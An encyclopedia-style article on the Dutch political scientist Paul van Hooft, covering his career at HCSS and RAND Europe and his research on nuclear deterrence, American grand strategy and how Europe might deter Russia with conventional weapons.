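# Paul van Hooft: his career, from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies to RAND Europe, and his work on deterrence and AI

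## His career from Amsterdam to RAND Europe

Paul van Hooft is a Dutch political scientist who studies American grand strategy, the defence of Europe and nuclear weapons. He is a research leader at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, and heads its Deterrence Initiative. Before that he spent about four years at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank. Most of his work is on deterrence, which means trying to keep an adversary from attacking by convincing it that an attack would bring it too much harm or be too unlikely to succeed. He mainly asks whether the United States can still deter attacks on its allies, and what Europeans should do if it cannot or will not. In a small part of this work, he considers how artificial intelligence affects decisions about nuclear weapons.

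### Amsterdam, Florence and MIT

Van Hooft earned his MSc and PhD in international relations at the University of Amsterdam, according to RAND. His dissertation examined how a country's experience of war affects its later grand strategy. Grand strategy is a state's long-term view of which threats and interests matter most and how to use its military, economic and diplomatic means to meet them. Keeping American troops in Western Europe for decades after 1945, for example, was a choice of grand strategy. The Dutch and Flemish political science associations awarded the dissertation their 2016 prize.

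Van Hooft then held two postdoctoral posts, which HCSS dates to 2016–2018 and 2018–2020. The first was a Max Weber Fellowship at the European University Institute, a postgraduate university near Florence. The second was in the Security Studies Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he spent the first year on a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship, which supports research on nuclear weapons and policy. His nuclear work therefore dates back to at least 2018, well before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine revived interest in the subject in Europe. In 2020 the journal *Security Studies* published his article on how America's distance from other great powers shapes its grand strategy, an idea he has kept returning to.

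### The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, 2020 to 2024

In 2020 van Hooft joined HCSS as a senior strategic analyst. Rob de Wijk had founded the institute in 2007 and stepped back as general director in 2014, but stayed in its management, according to *De Toekomst van Denktanks*, Willemsen's (2026) report on his farewell symposium. Willemsen (2026) lists the institute's fields as geopolitics, security and strategy in the introduction to *Paul Sinning neemt afscheid als CEO van HCSS*, an interview with the departing chief executive. Both pieces appeared on the institute's own website, so their praise for its influence should be read with some caution.

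HCSS studies governments and also does research for them. While there, van Hooft and Tim Sweijs edited *Arms Control and Deterrence* (Colbourn, 2023), a paper on the Euromissiles, the intermediate-range nuclear missiles over which NATO and the Soviet Union confronted each other in the late Cold War. HCSS produced it under PROGRESS, a research framework agreement with the Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence. The paper carries a notice that the authors alone are responsible for its contents and that the ministries do not necessarily endorse them. This arrangement is common among European think tanks and does not make the findings suspect, but the ministries that would have to act on such research were also the institute's clients.

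Van Hooft headed three programmes at HCSS. The Strategic Stability, Deterrence and Arms Control programme, to which Colbourn's paper belonged, dealt with nuclear weapons and the agreements that limit them. Europe in the Indo-Pacific dealt with Europe's role in the region from the Indian Ocean to the western Pacific, where the United States and China compete most directly. The third programme covered the future of transatlantic relations. He connects these subjects in his writing, because American forces and attention that go to Asia are not available to Europe, and doubts about American protection lead allies to look for other ways to deter an attack.

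Van Hooft also became a familiar voice in the Dutch media during these years. According to HCSS, he contributed in August 2023 to a video explaining why the number of deployable nuclear weapons was rising again, made by NOS op 3, a channel of the Dutch public broadcaster. He appeared more often in the first half of 2024. HCSS's list of his appearances between 20 February and 6 May includes the newspapers *Trouw* and *Reformatorisch Dagblad*, the news site NU.nl, several broadcasts on the business station BNR and an hour on national public radio. He also wrote an opinion article for the newspaper *NRC*. The hosts of one BNR programme he appeared on included De Wijk, the founder of HCSS, where van Hooft worked.

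Journalists asked van Hooft to comment on news events such as a Polish offer to host NATO nuclear weapons, a Russian nuclear exercise and the fighting between Iran and Israel. He also spoke before the foreign affairs committee of the House of Representatives, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, on 15 February and 24 April 2024. Both sessions were round-table talks, in which the committee questions invited specialists but takes no decision. For the February session, he wrote a position paper on nuclear weapons and European security, which HCSS's *Tweede Kamer rondetafelgesprek* (2024) summarises. In the paper, he urged European states to strengthen their own conventional (non-nuclear) deterrence without waiting for Washington.

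Van Hooft was pessimistic about arms control when he spoke to the committee. The Cold War had been hard enough to manage with two superpowers and a few smaller nuclear states, he said, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had since joined them. The American arsenal now had to deter both Russia and China. He thought governments should begin by lowering tensions, and that they had little choice but to negotiate with states they found objectionable. By the April session, AI had also come up. *Trouw* asked in the headline of its story that day whether AI would help against the nuclear threat or do the opposite.

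### RAND Europe since 2024

Van Hooft moved from HCSS to RAND Europe in the middle of 2024. HCSS still called him its senior strategic analyst in the list that ran to 6 May. By 6 September he was Research Leader for Defence and Security at RAND Europe, according to *Paul van Hooft*, a biography on the website of the Estonian security think tank ICDS.

RAND Europe, his new employer, is the European arm of RAND, an American research organisation that began after the Second World War as a research division of the US Air Force. According to Security Delta, a Dutch network of security organisations, RAND employs around 2,000 people, about 200 of them in Europe and 15 in the Netherlands. RAND Europe is not-for-profit and has offices in Cambridge, Brussels and The Hague, each with its own legal entity. It works for governments, foundations, charities and companies on subjects from defence to health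 care and education. Van Hooft belongs to the Dutch office, so he stayed in The Hague when he changed jobs.

Research leader is a senior grade in that office, where RAND Europe also employs research assistants, junior analysts, analysts and senior analysts. Van Hooft's published work gives a better idea of what the job involves. In September 2025 he and two colleagues published *Can More British and French Nuclear Cooperation Help Deter Russia?* (Wolford, Black and van Hooft, 2025) in the American online magazine *War on the Rocks*, addressing policymakers looking for alternatives to American protection. A month later he and colleagues discussed the balance between conventional and nuclear weapons in a RAND Europe webinar, *Can Europe Deter Russia?* (Horton, van Hooft and colleagues, 2025).

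He also helped to open a seminar series on nuclear deterrence for early- and mid-career researchers, officials and military planners. RAND Europe organises the series with support from the Defence Nuclear Organisation, the part of the British defence ministry responsible for the country's nuclear weapons programme. Van Hooft gave the first session, on basic concepts, on 11 June 2025. Eleven more had followed by the end of April 2026, on subjects including the nuclear thinking of Russia, China, France and Britain and crises between India and Pakistan. The seminars are part of a larger project on inadvertent escalation, in which a state unintentionally escalates a conflict by crossing a threshold that matters to its rival. In a war between NATO and Russia, for example, an attack on a radar that serves both conventional and nuclear forces might look to its owner like the start of a nuclear attack.

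In late July 2026, RAND listed van Hooft as a research leader and head of the RAND Europe Deterrence Initiative (REDI). His RAND profile does not give the initiative's starting date or describe its programme. The Estonian biography of September 2024 mentions only the research leader post, which suggests that he took on the initiative later. The seminars and the articles on Russia fit the initiative's name, but attributing them all to it would be a guess.

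RAND Europe's clients also include a defence ministry. The British Ministry of Defence commissioned *Evolving Russian perceptions of the British and French nuclear deterrents*, a review of Russian military experts' publications, and paid for it through its Nuclear Deterrence Fund. To judge how far van Hooft's views depend on his employer, readers can at least compare his work at HCSS and RAND Europe. He recommended conventional weapons for Europe's deterrence while at HCSS, and two years into his time at RAND Europe he was still examining their role, with more attention to their dangers.

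Van Hooft has taught at Leiden University alongside both jobs. In its profile of him, HCSS listed his subject as grand strategy; in 2024 it listed nuclear weapons and international security, as RAND does. ICDS and ONE Conference's speaker biography, *Paul van Hooft*, call him an adjunct professor, but RAND says only that he teaches there, which is the safer description.

### Deterrence and strategic stability

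A nuclear threat deters only if the state making it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability. Submarines are the best-known way to secure it, because they are hard to find at sea. If two rivals both have this capability, neither can expect to escape destruction by striking first.

Extended deterrence is a promise by one state to defend another, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so that a third state does not attack it. The United States has made such promises to its NATO allies, Japan and South Korea, but they are much harder to believe than a state's threat to defend itself. In *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, van Hooft traces the difficulty to unequal stakes. The ally's survival is at stake, and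 probably the aggressor's too, while the protector could stay out and survive. On Dutch radio, he described the Cold War version of the problem by asking whether Americans would really give up New York or Los Angeles for Paris, Bonn or The Hague.

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no strong reason to build for a first strike or to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. A simple case shows how each part of this condition can fail. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in fixed silos, with three warheads on every missile. If one warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two independent shots have a 99 per cent chance. Both governments can then work out that either state could use 67 of its missiles to aim 200 warheads at the other, expect only one enemy missile to survive, and still have 33 of its own.

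In peacetime, this calculation gives each state a reason to build more missiles, and each addition alarms the other. They lack first-strike stability, which holds when neither side believes that either could destroy the other's arsenal first. Van Hooft also calls this deterrence stability or arms race stability. If the same two states quarrel over a border and one sees movement at the other's missile bases, its leaders may not want a war. But if they wait and the movement turns out to be an attack, they lose nearly everything, and they know that their opponents are reasoning the same way. The two states have then also lost crisis stability, which holds when neither side feels it must use its nuclear weapons before it loses them.

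Moving some of the missiles to submarines would ease both fears but not remove them, since a government whose missiles are safe at sea can still worry that an attack will cut the communications it needs to order a launch. Even if both sides have a secure second strike, each may feel free to start a smaller war, betting that the other will not risk annihilation over it. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox, and van Hooft included it in his opening seminar in 2025.

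Extended deterrence and strategic stability also conflict. A protector that fears for its own cities will be slow to risk them for an ally, so the United States has long sought damage limitation, meaning efforts to reduce the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do by destroying them first, intercepting them or disrupting their command. Moscow and Beijing see these efforts as an attempt to take away their second strike. Van Hooft accepts that this worry has some merit, but he also finds their complaints self-serving. He argues that some instability may be an unavoidable result of a promise that kept a number of American allies from building their own nuclear weapons.

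## American grand strategy and the protection of allies

Van Hooft has studied why the United States, which no country is in a position to invade, has promised since the late 1940s to fight for allies across two oceans. In his dissertation, he traced the strategies of the United States and three European countries to their experience of the Second World War. He has since put more weight on geography, arguing that the oceans protect the United States but also give other countries reason to doubt that it would fight for its allies.

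### Victory and defeat

In his dissertation, *The future in the past* (2015), van Hooft asked how winning or losing a war changes the way a state later uses force and diplomacy. He compared the United States, Britain, France and Germany, drawing on statistics, historical research, official documents and fifty interviews with policymakers from the four countries. He also used counterfactual thought experiments about how past events might have gone differently. He found that victory makes states more inclined to use force and less inclined to use diplomacy, and that defeat does the opposite.

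In his explanation, policymakers learn from war which threats to take seriously, which weapons to value and which alliances to seek. Victory also gives them the legitimacy and influence to act on those lessons, while defeat constrains them. On this account, an American official in 1950 could cite the victory of 1945 to argue for keeping an army abroad, while Germany's defeat made it harder for a West German official to argue for a stronger army. Van Hooft concluded that these habits of thought still shaped transatlantic relations.

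The United States left the war as the richest and strongest country as well as a victor, and either its power or its victory could explain its readiness to use force. France is hard to classify because it lost in 1940 but sat with the victors in 1945, so much depends on which of those years its leaders remembered. Victory also doesn't explain why allies should doubt a country so willing to fight, a question van Hooft took up next.

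### Why distance makes a promise doubtful

In *All-In or All-Out* (2020), van Hooft entered a dispute among American scholars. Supporters of "deep engagement" want the United States to keep its alliances and its forces abroad. Advocates of retrenchment, often called offshore balancing, want to bring most of those forces home because they think such commitments provoke other major powers and let allies spend too little on defence. They say the US Navy could always carry an army back if one state threatened to dominate Europe or Asia. Van Hooft thinks offshore balancing would probably fail in Asia, but he also doubts that deep engagement can avoid a dangerous escalation with China.

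Van Hooft starts from insularity, the position of a great power that water separates from all the others. He set out the reasoning most plainly in *Don’t Knock Yourself Out*, an essay for War on the Rocks in February 2021. The United States dominates its own hemisphere and is safer than any great power before it, including Britain, which was close enough to the continent to fear invasion or blockade. It can therefore choose its wars. Its rivals and allies in Europe and Asia have much more at stake, and they know that the United States can stay out of a war or withdraw the troops it has sent.

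To make up for this, the United States stations forces abroad and tries to stay so far ahead in technology that it could win quickly and with few losses. The government also exaggerates the threat to persuade voters who are in no obvious danger. During the Cold War, the United States became increasingly entangled in Europe and in smaller conflicts elsewhere to prove that it would keep its word, while its leaders described the struggle in increasingly stark ideological terms. A moderate commitment convinces nobody, so American policy swings between doing too much and wanting to leave, the two extremes that Van Hooft's title refers to.

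In *Why Do We Need to Study Naval Power*, a review of the journal issue that carried the article, Patalano (2021) found this an effective challenge to the case for offshore balancing. He agreed that a country that needs bases and supplies all over the world cannot easily limit its political commitments. Haglund (2023), in *In for a penny, in for a pound*, argues that the United States first practised offshore balancing in 1941, and that the policy led straight to total war and then to decades of containing the Soviet Union. He rejects the common view that 1917 was an earlier case, because historians have found little evidence that fear for America's physical security drove Woodrow Wilson's decision to enter the First World War. His argument supports van Hooft's view that a limited role is hard to keep limited, though it rests mostly on a single conflict.

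In *Revisiting Insularity and Expansion*, Schuessler, Shifrinson and Blagden (2022) start from the same geography but are more optimistic about its effects. They argue that a power with no enemies nearby can use more of its strength abroad. It also looks less threatening than a strong neighbour would, so countries that fear a neighbour invite it in. They expect this where one state threatens to dominate a region or where several great powers compete there, as in Europe after 1945. In their account, distance makes American protection easier to offer and more attractive to accept, whereas van Hooft sees large deployments as an expensive way to address allies' doubts that the United States would defend them. Both can be true at different times. An ally may welcome a distant protector because it is distant, and start to worry once the protector's own cities are within range of enemy weapons.

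### An American city for a European one

In 1957, the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite and showed that its rockets could reach the United States. Western Europeans began to fear "decoupling", meaning that Washington would separate its own safety from theirs.

Suppose that Russia seizes a strip of Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike on any NATO force that tries to take it back, and that the American president can respond only by firing long-range missiles at Russian cities. If the president fired them, Russia would destroy New York in return. If the president did nothing, Estonia would lose the territory and every other ally would have reason to doubt American protection. Van Hooft uses an old phrase for this choice, "surrender or suicide", and describes how the United States has tried to avoid it.

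Troops on the ground are the oldest signal of America's commitment to its allies. American soldiers in Estonia would help to defend it, and because they would be among the first to die, the United States would be in the war from the first day. In his 2020 chapter on the United States and extended deterrence, van Hooft wrote that long-range weapons might help defend an ally from a distance but could not draw the United States into a war in this way. He supposed that the American promise must lose its force below some level of presence, but nobody knows what that level is, so allies have watched troop numbers closely. Alexander Lanoszka's book *Atomic Assurance*, which van Hooft reviewed, traces how American alliance policy affected the nuclear ambitions of West Germany, Japan and South Korea. By 2026 van Hooft thought that the signal had arguably worked too well, since allies took any movement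 of troops as a sign that the Americans were about to leave.

Smaller nuclear weapons are supposed to give the president an option between surrender and all-out nuclear war, such as a single strike on a military target. In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed a low-yield warhead, one with a relatively small explosion, for the missiles on its submarines. Van Hooft was sceptical because the Russians would see a missile rising from the sea but could not tell whether it carried one small warhead or opened an all-out attack. They might not wait for it to land before responding. He also asked what the warhead would hit. In the Cold War NATO could have aimed at Soviet forces and supply lines in Eastern Europe, outside the Soviet Union's borders. In the Estonian case, the president would have to choose between a target in Russia and one in Estonia, the country he was trying to save.

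The United States has also pursued damage limitation. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has argued that the side with more nuclear weapons tends to get its way in a crisis, which would make superiority worth having. Van Hooft called this a highly controversial reading of the record.

The promise may still deter better than his account suggests, because an attacker need only believe that the president might retaliate. If Moscow valued the Estonian strip at 1 and the harm from nuclear retaliation at 200, it would expect to lose more than it gained from the seizure once it put the chance of retaliation above about one in 200. Van Hooft connects this argument with the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance, and he accepts that American deterrence appeared to have worked for about seventy years.

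But the same odds would alarm Estonia, whose government would face a 199 in 200 chance of no retaliation if Russia attacked anyway. A promise can therefore deter an enemy without reassuring an ally. Much of van Hooft's evidence for doubt concerns allies, such as their complaints and their interest in having their own nuclear weapons, and it shows less about what Moscow or Beijing believes. Some of this evidence even suggests that allies see value in an American promise. Poland has repeatedly asked to join NATO's nuclear sharing, under which allied aircraft would deliver American bombs in wartime, and South Korean leaders have explored a similar arrangement.

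### NATO enlargement and rival explanations

American commitments grew after the Soviet Union collapsed, though they should have shrunk if the United States overcommits itself to convince a dangerous rival. In *Land rush* (2020), van Hooft used interviews with American officials to explain this growth. He found that they worried about instability in Europe and elsewhere and were used to treating NATO as the centre of European security. Neither Russia nor the Europeans could restrain them. Successive administrations admitted new members to NATO, extended the area in which it operated and made sure that no European security organisation could compete with it.

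In an October 2020 essay, van Hooft credited NATO enlargement with helping to unify Germany and making Central and Eastern Europe safer, but criticised how Washington carried it out. He argued that Europeans had to stretch their armed forces over more tasks and lost some of their ability to agree on a strategy, while the alliance had more territory to defend. Interviews with American officials are good evidence of what Washington wanted, but weaker evidence that Europeans would have organised their own defence if Washington had let them. European governments had their own reasons to let the Americans pay. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised a further objection, because Ukraine was outside NATO, and Russia has not invaded the Baltic states, which had joined.

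The officials' attachment to NATO also fits an institutional explanation at least as well as a geographical one, since organisations outlive their first purpose and the people who run them find new work for them. Others argue from ideology that Americans protect fellow democracies because they want a world of democracies. Van Hooft treats much of the language about democracy as a way of selling commitments to voters. He is broadly a realist, explaining what states do mainly by their power and insecurity. He and Freyberg-Inan defended realism in a chapter, but claimed only that it accounts for broad, long-term patterns in Europe.

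Domestic politics is harder for him to set aside. HCSS's *Twilight of Atlanticism* (2024) divides the American debate into several camps, including liberal internationalists, "prioritisers", restrainers and the America First movement. The distance across the oceans is constant, so it cannot explain why policy changed between the presidencies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. It may explain why an American president is free to change policy so much, which is a more modest and more convincing claim.

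*All-In or All-Out* is also hard to disprove, because both a big commitment and a sudden withdrawal fit its title, and only a lasting moderate policy would clearly count against it. The problem is common in this field. *Disentangling Grand Strategy* (2018) argues that scholars debating American strategy seldom identify the theories behind their positions or turn them into testable propositions.

### China and the Western Pacific

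Van Hooft wrote the geographical argument with China in mind. China has built missiles, submarines and sensors that threaten American ships, and the few air bases and ports they depend on, as far away as Guam. It could succeed without winning a war, by inflicting enough losses that Americans ask why they are there, much as insurgents did in Afghanistan and Iraq. In 2020 Washington responded with a plan to expand the navy from 297 ships to 500, many of them unmanned, but van Hooft pointed out that the country lacked the shipyards.

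Van Hooft saw four ways a war could go if deterrence failed. The United States could lose, or win with heavy losses, and in both cases it would struggle to replace its ships and find the will to continue. It could win easily by destroying missile launchers and command posts on the Chinese mainland, but this would risk inadvertent nuclear escalation. It could also win easily without nuclear escalation, though he noted that even American experts doubted this.

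In *All-In or All-Out*, this reasoning led to a stark choice between dangerous escalation and retreat. The 2021 essay argues for a third course, in which the United States stops trying to command the Western Pacific and helps its allies deny it to China, mainly by supplying them with precision weapons. Crossing water under missile fire is as hard for a Chinese fleet as for an American one. The proposal is sensible, but it softens the dilemma considerably. Patalano had noticed that the journal issue left out what maritime alliances could do to keep the peace, and van Hooft's solution depends on them. American troops would still be needed, and they would have to accept danger to show that their country had something at stake. Van Hooft was unsure whether the American public would or should agree to that.

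In his 2020 chapter, van Hooft criticised American officials for overstating China's nuclear programme and saw no sign of a radical expansion. That judgement has not held up. By 2026 he was writing that China had more than doubled its strategic arsenal in recent years.

### Where American attention went

Van Hooft expected Asia to draw American forces away from Europe. In *A Two-Theater Tragedy* (April 2024), Sweijs and van Hooft warned that a war over Taiwan would leave a gap in Europe's conventional defences even if Europeans stayed out of it. They also advised against dividing Europe's limited forces between its own neighbourhood and the Indo-Pacific, because Europeans could contribute more at home.

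Events in 2025 and 2026 support van Hooft's argument about Europe. The Trump administration ended American aid to Ukraine in 2025. In its 2026 National Defense Strategy, it ranked Europe third among the regions that matter to the United States and told European allies to take over their own conventional defence, while still promising them nuclear protection. By van Hooft's reasoning, this combination is unstable because American troops in Europe made the nuclear promise believable. He now argues that allies care more about America's political commitment than about how many warheads it has.

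The strategy, however, put the Western Hemisphere ahead of the Indo-Pacific, and the war that drew in American forces in 2026 was against Iran. War on the Rocks (2026), returning to the warning that Sweijs and van Hooft had given two years earlier, reported that the fighting had exposed a shortage of air defence interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. It had also drawn American ships to the Gulf and the Indian Ocean, leaving European members of NATO with less to call on. Sweijs and van Hooft had been right about how a distant war would weaken Europe, but they had a war in the Pacific in mind.

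Early in 2026 the administration also said it would acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member, by any means necessary. It later threatened to leave the alliance after its members declined to send their navies to the Gulf. Van Hooft's theory accounts for a protector that cares too little about its allies to risk a war for them, but it doesn't explain why such a protector would threaten to take their territory.

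## How Europe should deter Russia

Van Hooft thinks Europeans should respond to their doubts about American protection mainly by buying advanced conventional weapons. They could then use that strength to bring Russia back to arms control talks. He argues this most briefly in *Kernwapens en Europese Veiligheid* (2024), his position paper for the Dutch parliament. He explains his reasoning more fully in *Good Fear, Bad Fear* (2023), which he wrote at HCSS with Davis Ellison, and in *Deter, Compete, and Engage*, a chapter for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

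### Between small threats and all-out war

Russia has about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads, which can reach distant cities and bases, and another 1,000 to 2,000 "tactical" ones with lower yields. France has 290 warheads and Britain 225. In a March 2025 article for The Conversation, republished by RAND as *Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), van Hooft argued that the two smaller arsenals are enough to deter an attack on France or Britain itself. They could do unacceptable damage to Moscow and St Petersburg, and the submarines that carry most of the warheads would very probably survive a first strike.

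Van Hooft worries more about a smaller crisis, in which Russia pressures a Baltic state and uses nuclear threats to keep that country's allies away. He expects this rather than a full-scale invasion. If Russia exploded one tactical nuclear weapon over an Estonian base, the French president could order a single nuclear "warning shot" from a Rafale fighter, but Britain has no small nuclear weapon of its own. Beyond that, both countries have only strategic weapons, which would leave them with the choice American presidents once faced between surrender and suicide. NATO's nuclear sharing would not fill this gap, because only the American president can release the bombs.

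Van Hooft told the Dutch parliament that larger French and British nuclear arsenals would be far more destabilising than conventional weapons, and new nuclear states even more so. A country that started to build a bomb would need years to finish it, and Russia would have a reason to attack first. A weapon under common European control would have the same problem, and somebody would also need the authority to fire it within minutes. If a council of governments had to agree, Russia could hope that one of them would refuse. Few governments would hand the decision to a single European official, so a common weapon is almost impossible without a much closer political union.

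Van Hooft would rather Europe bought long-range cruise missiles, stealth aircraft, missile defences and possibly hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. In the Baltic case, Europeans could use them against the invading units, their reinforcements and their supplies. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, because it persuades an attacker that the attack would fail. In a Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussion, Ulrich Kühn, a German arms control specialist, also put conventional forces first, with somewhat modified French and British nuclear arsenals as a backstop.

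### Two kinds of strategic stability

Van Hooft also wants these weapons for bargaining. Most of the treaties that limited arms in Europe have collapsed since 2002. The one Europeans miss most, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, ended in 2019. It had banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of the ranges needed to hit European cities from Russia.

He connects this collapse with what he now calls the third nuclear age. The first was the Cold War, and in the second governments worried mainly about terrorists and "rogue" states getting the bomb. The third has many nuclear-armed rivals, a fast-growing Chinese arsenal and new technologies such as AI. He and his HCSS colleagues still called the present period the second age in a 2022 report, so the label is recent and the boundary is loose. For Europe, this means that Washington hesitates to accept new limits with Russia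 unless China joins, which could take a very long time.

In the American Academy chapter, van Hooft separates two meanings of strategic stability. Type I is the nuclear balance, including first-strike stability and crisis stability. Type II depends on whether the great powers accept the political order, such as borders, maritime zones and regional arrangements. American and most European officials usually mean Type I, while Russia and China use the broader Type II meaning and treat agreement on the political order as a precondition for talks about weapons.

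If nuclear threats are Russia's best means of discouraging Ukraine's supporters, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons would weaken its position and preserve the order it wants to change. China has a similar reason to avoid limits while it contests Taiwan's status. Both governments also say that the United States upset the order first by overreaching after the Cold War. Disputes about weapons can deepen this distrust. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, Russia became more convinced that the Americans wanted to overturn the settlement in Europe.

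Europeans can't easily meet Russia's precondition, because most of NATO's European members would refuse to promise that Ukraine will never join. Van Hooft also doubts that any concession would satisfy the current Russian government. He would therefore leave the political dispute unresolved for now and put pressure on the nuclear balance.

### Good fear and bad fear

The model is NATO's "dual-track" decision of 1979. NATO announced that it would deploy 572 American nuclear missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate limits on both sides. Talks began in 1981, but the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983 when the first missiles arrived. It returned in 1985, and the superpowers signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

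Van Hooft and Ellison want to repeat this with conventional weapons. They distinguish "good fear", which leads an adversary to negotiate, from "bad fear", which leads it to escalate. A buildup should be gradual, so that Russia has time to respond, and the two sides should be able to bargain over its size. The buildup should not threaten the survival of the Russian state or regime.

Suppose Europeans announced 100 new cruise missiles a year for ten years. Russian planners would see their position getting worse, but they could also calculate that a treaty in the third year would stop the total at 300 instead of 1,000. If the planners instead discovered a computer intrusion that could cut Russia's leaders off from their missile forces, they would have nothing to count and no way to verify its removal. They might raise the alert level or let local commanders order a launch.

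By these tests, van Hooft and Ellison favour stealth aircraft, precision missiles and, more hesitantly, missile defence. They reject anti-satellite weapons and cyberattacks on missile systems. Missiles offer the clearest trade, because each side could give up the same kind of weapon under a new INF-style treaty. Van Hooft and Ellison concede that Russia would probably not give up missiles in return for limits on aircraft alone, and that Europeans would be reluctant to dismantle expensive missile defences.

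Van Hooft and Ellison support their choice with a 2022 survey of Russian specialists, who ranked precision weapons and missile defence above the nuclear weapons of countries other than the United States. But the specialists were thinking mainly of American forces. European missiles that needed American satellites to find their targets would give Europe little leverage of its own, so van Hooft and Ellison want Europe to duplicate some of that equipment.

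Van Hooft and Ellison acknowledge that a Soviet leader other than Mikhail Gorbachev might have escalated instead, which also weakens the precedent. The political order was less in dispute then, since the Soviet Union and the West had accepted Europe's frontiers at Helsinki in 1975. Russia is now fighting to move one of them. Pressure on its nuclear forces might make a treaty more valuable to Moscow, but Russia would still have a political reason to refuse.

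Russia may also want a different trade. *Russian Inconsistency on Arms Control Is an Opportunity for Europe*, published by the American think tank CSIS, describes Russian officials changing their position on talks from month to month while steadily insisting that Europe's nuclear powers take part. If Europeans offered to limit conventional missiles, Russia might want to count British and French warheads, which Britain and France could least do without.

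### How Russian experts see Britain and France

RAND Europe reviewed Russian military writing from 2010 to 2024 for the British defence ministry. Van Hooft and his co-authors present the review as their own work in their September 2025 *War on the Rocks* article.

The Russian experts wrote mostly about American nuclear weapons. They believed Britain could do unacceptable damage to Russia, but saw its dependence on the United States, which supplies its Trident missiles, as a weakness. They considered the French arsenal independent and highly credible but did not think France directed it at Russia, partly because French leaders had seemed friendlier. They also considered long-range conventional strikes important to deterrence, which supports van Hooft's main recommendation.

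Their view of France began to change in 2025, when President Emmanuel Macron spoke more openly about protecting other Europeans. In July, Britain and France stated in the Northwood Declaration that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. Wolford and colleagues report that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, then said Moscow would account for the two countries' combined arsenals in its planning.

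What Russian experts argue in published articles may differ from what President Vladimir Putin would believe in a crisis. Ryabkov also had an interest in making the cooperation look provocative. Even so, the Russians seem to have responded mainly to what French and British leaders said, before the two countries had added much to their arsenals. This is some evidence that political commitments can strengthen deterrence without more warheads.

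Van Hooft's view of the British and French nuclear option has shifted since 2024. In his paper for parliament, he treated larger arsenals mainly as a danger to avoid. A year later, in The Conversation, he still preferred conventional weapons, but proposed that France join NATO's Nuclear Planning Group or that Europeans create their own deterrence council. He also suggested that other countries' conventional forces could exercise alongside French nuclear forces. By September 2025, he and his co-authors welcomed closer nuclear cooperation and called stronger nuclear and conventional capabilities "an unavoidable necessity".

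He now gives nuclear weapons a larger role in deterring Russia, without reversing his earlier position. Long-range conventional missiles remain central to the 2025 article, which does not propose a new European bomb. The article had three authors, so its wording may not be exactly his. They welcomed Britain's plan to buy 12 F-35A aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, but Washington would still control those bombs.

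A Baltic crisis could come before Europe has the long-range missiles that the conventional plan requires. France, Germany, Italy and Poland agreed in 2024 to develop cruise missiles with ranges of 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres, and in 2025 Britain promised to produce 7,000 long-range weapons. Wolford and colleagues expect long delays because few European countries have experience with such missiles. In the American Academy chapter, van Hooft recommends a buildup over one to two decades so that Russia has time to negotiate, but in The Conversation he warned that Europe had little or no time to build its deterrent.

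### The risk of inadvertent escalation

The main difficulty comes from van Hooft's own research on the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation by Russia, which he published with Ellison and Sweijs as *Pathways to Disaster* in May 2023, a month after *Good Fear, Bad Fear*.

They identified four routes to it. Russia might mistake a defensive move for an attack. Its armed forces might push for aggressive action or make mistakes under strain. Its leaders might lack reliable information. The fourth route is conventional-nuclear entanglement. Conventional and nuclear forces, sensors and command systems overlap, so an attack on one looks like an attack on the other. They found that the war in Ukraine had increased all four risks, the strain on the armed forces most and entanglement least.

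Russia's Iskander missile is an example of entanglement because it can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Suppose Russia fires conventional Iskanders at an Estonian air base and a European cruise missile destroys the launcher. NATO has stopped a conventional attack, but Russia has also lost a launcher it might have needed for nuclear war. If NATO destroys several more launchers in the next hour, Russian commanders may conclude that it is trying to disarm them and that they must use the remaining ones or lose them.

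Van Hooft and colleagues list Europe's growing stock of advanced conventional weapons among the causes of this danger. They advise caution about placing missiles in Finland and Sweden, close to the nuclear bases on Russia's Kola Peninsula. Yet a month earlier, van Hooft and Ellison had described Finland's entry into NATO as a source of leverage, because modern aircraft could now threaten those bases.

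In *Good Fear, Bad Fear*, van Hooft and Ellison admit that such investments are dangerous without careful management. They accept less first-strike stability for some years in the hope of a treaty that would improve crisis stability later. They also think Russia is less likely to panic than a small nuclear power, since conventional missiles would not threaten its entire deterrent. Van Hooft considers the main alternative, more European nuclear weapons, even more dangerous.

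The size of Russia's arsenal makes Europe's conventional missiles less dangerous in a crisis, but also less useful for bargaining. If they can hardly endanger Russia's ability to retaliate, Moscow has less reason to make concessions to have them removed. If they can endanger it, the risk in a crisis returns. Van Hooft's argument requires Russian leaders to worry about the long-term threat from these missiles without fearing an imminent attack. That may be possible in peacetime, but it is harder in a crisis, because Europe could fire missiles it had bought over fifteen years within a few hours.

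How Europe would use the missiles therefore matters at least as much as how quickly it buys them. Strikes on Russian units in or near NATO territory serve deterrence by denial and are less risky than threats to strategic targets deep inside Russia, though such threats probably give more leverage. Van Hooft wants both, but Europe could adopt the first without the second. The case for denial is stronger because denial does not depend on Russia deciding to negotiate.

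Good fear can also be hard to contain. *What Is Europe's Strategy for Success Against Russia?* (2025), a RAND commentary first published in *NRC*, lists Russia's fears of attacks on its nuclear installations and of popular uprisings among the levers Europe could use. Threatening to start an uprising would plainly fail the 2023 test about the regime's survival.

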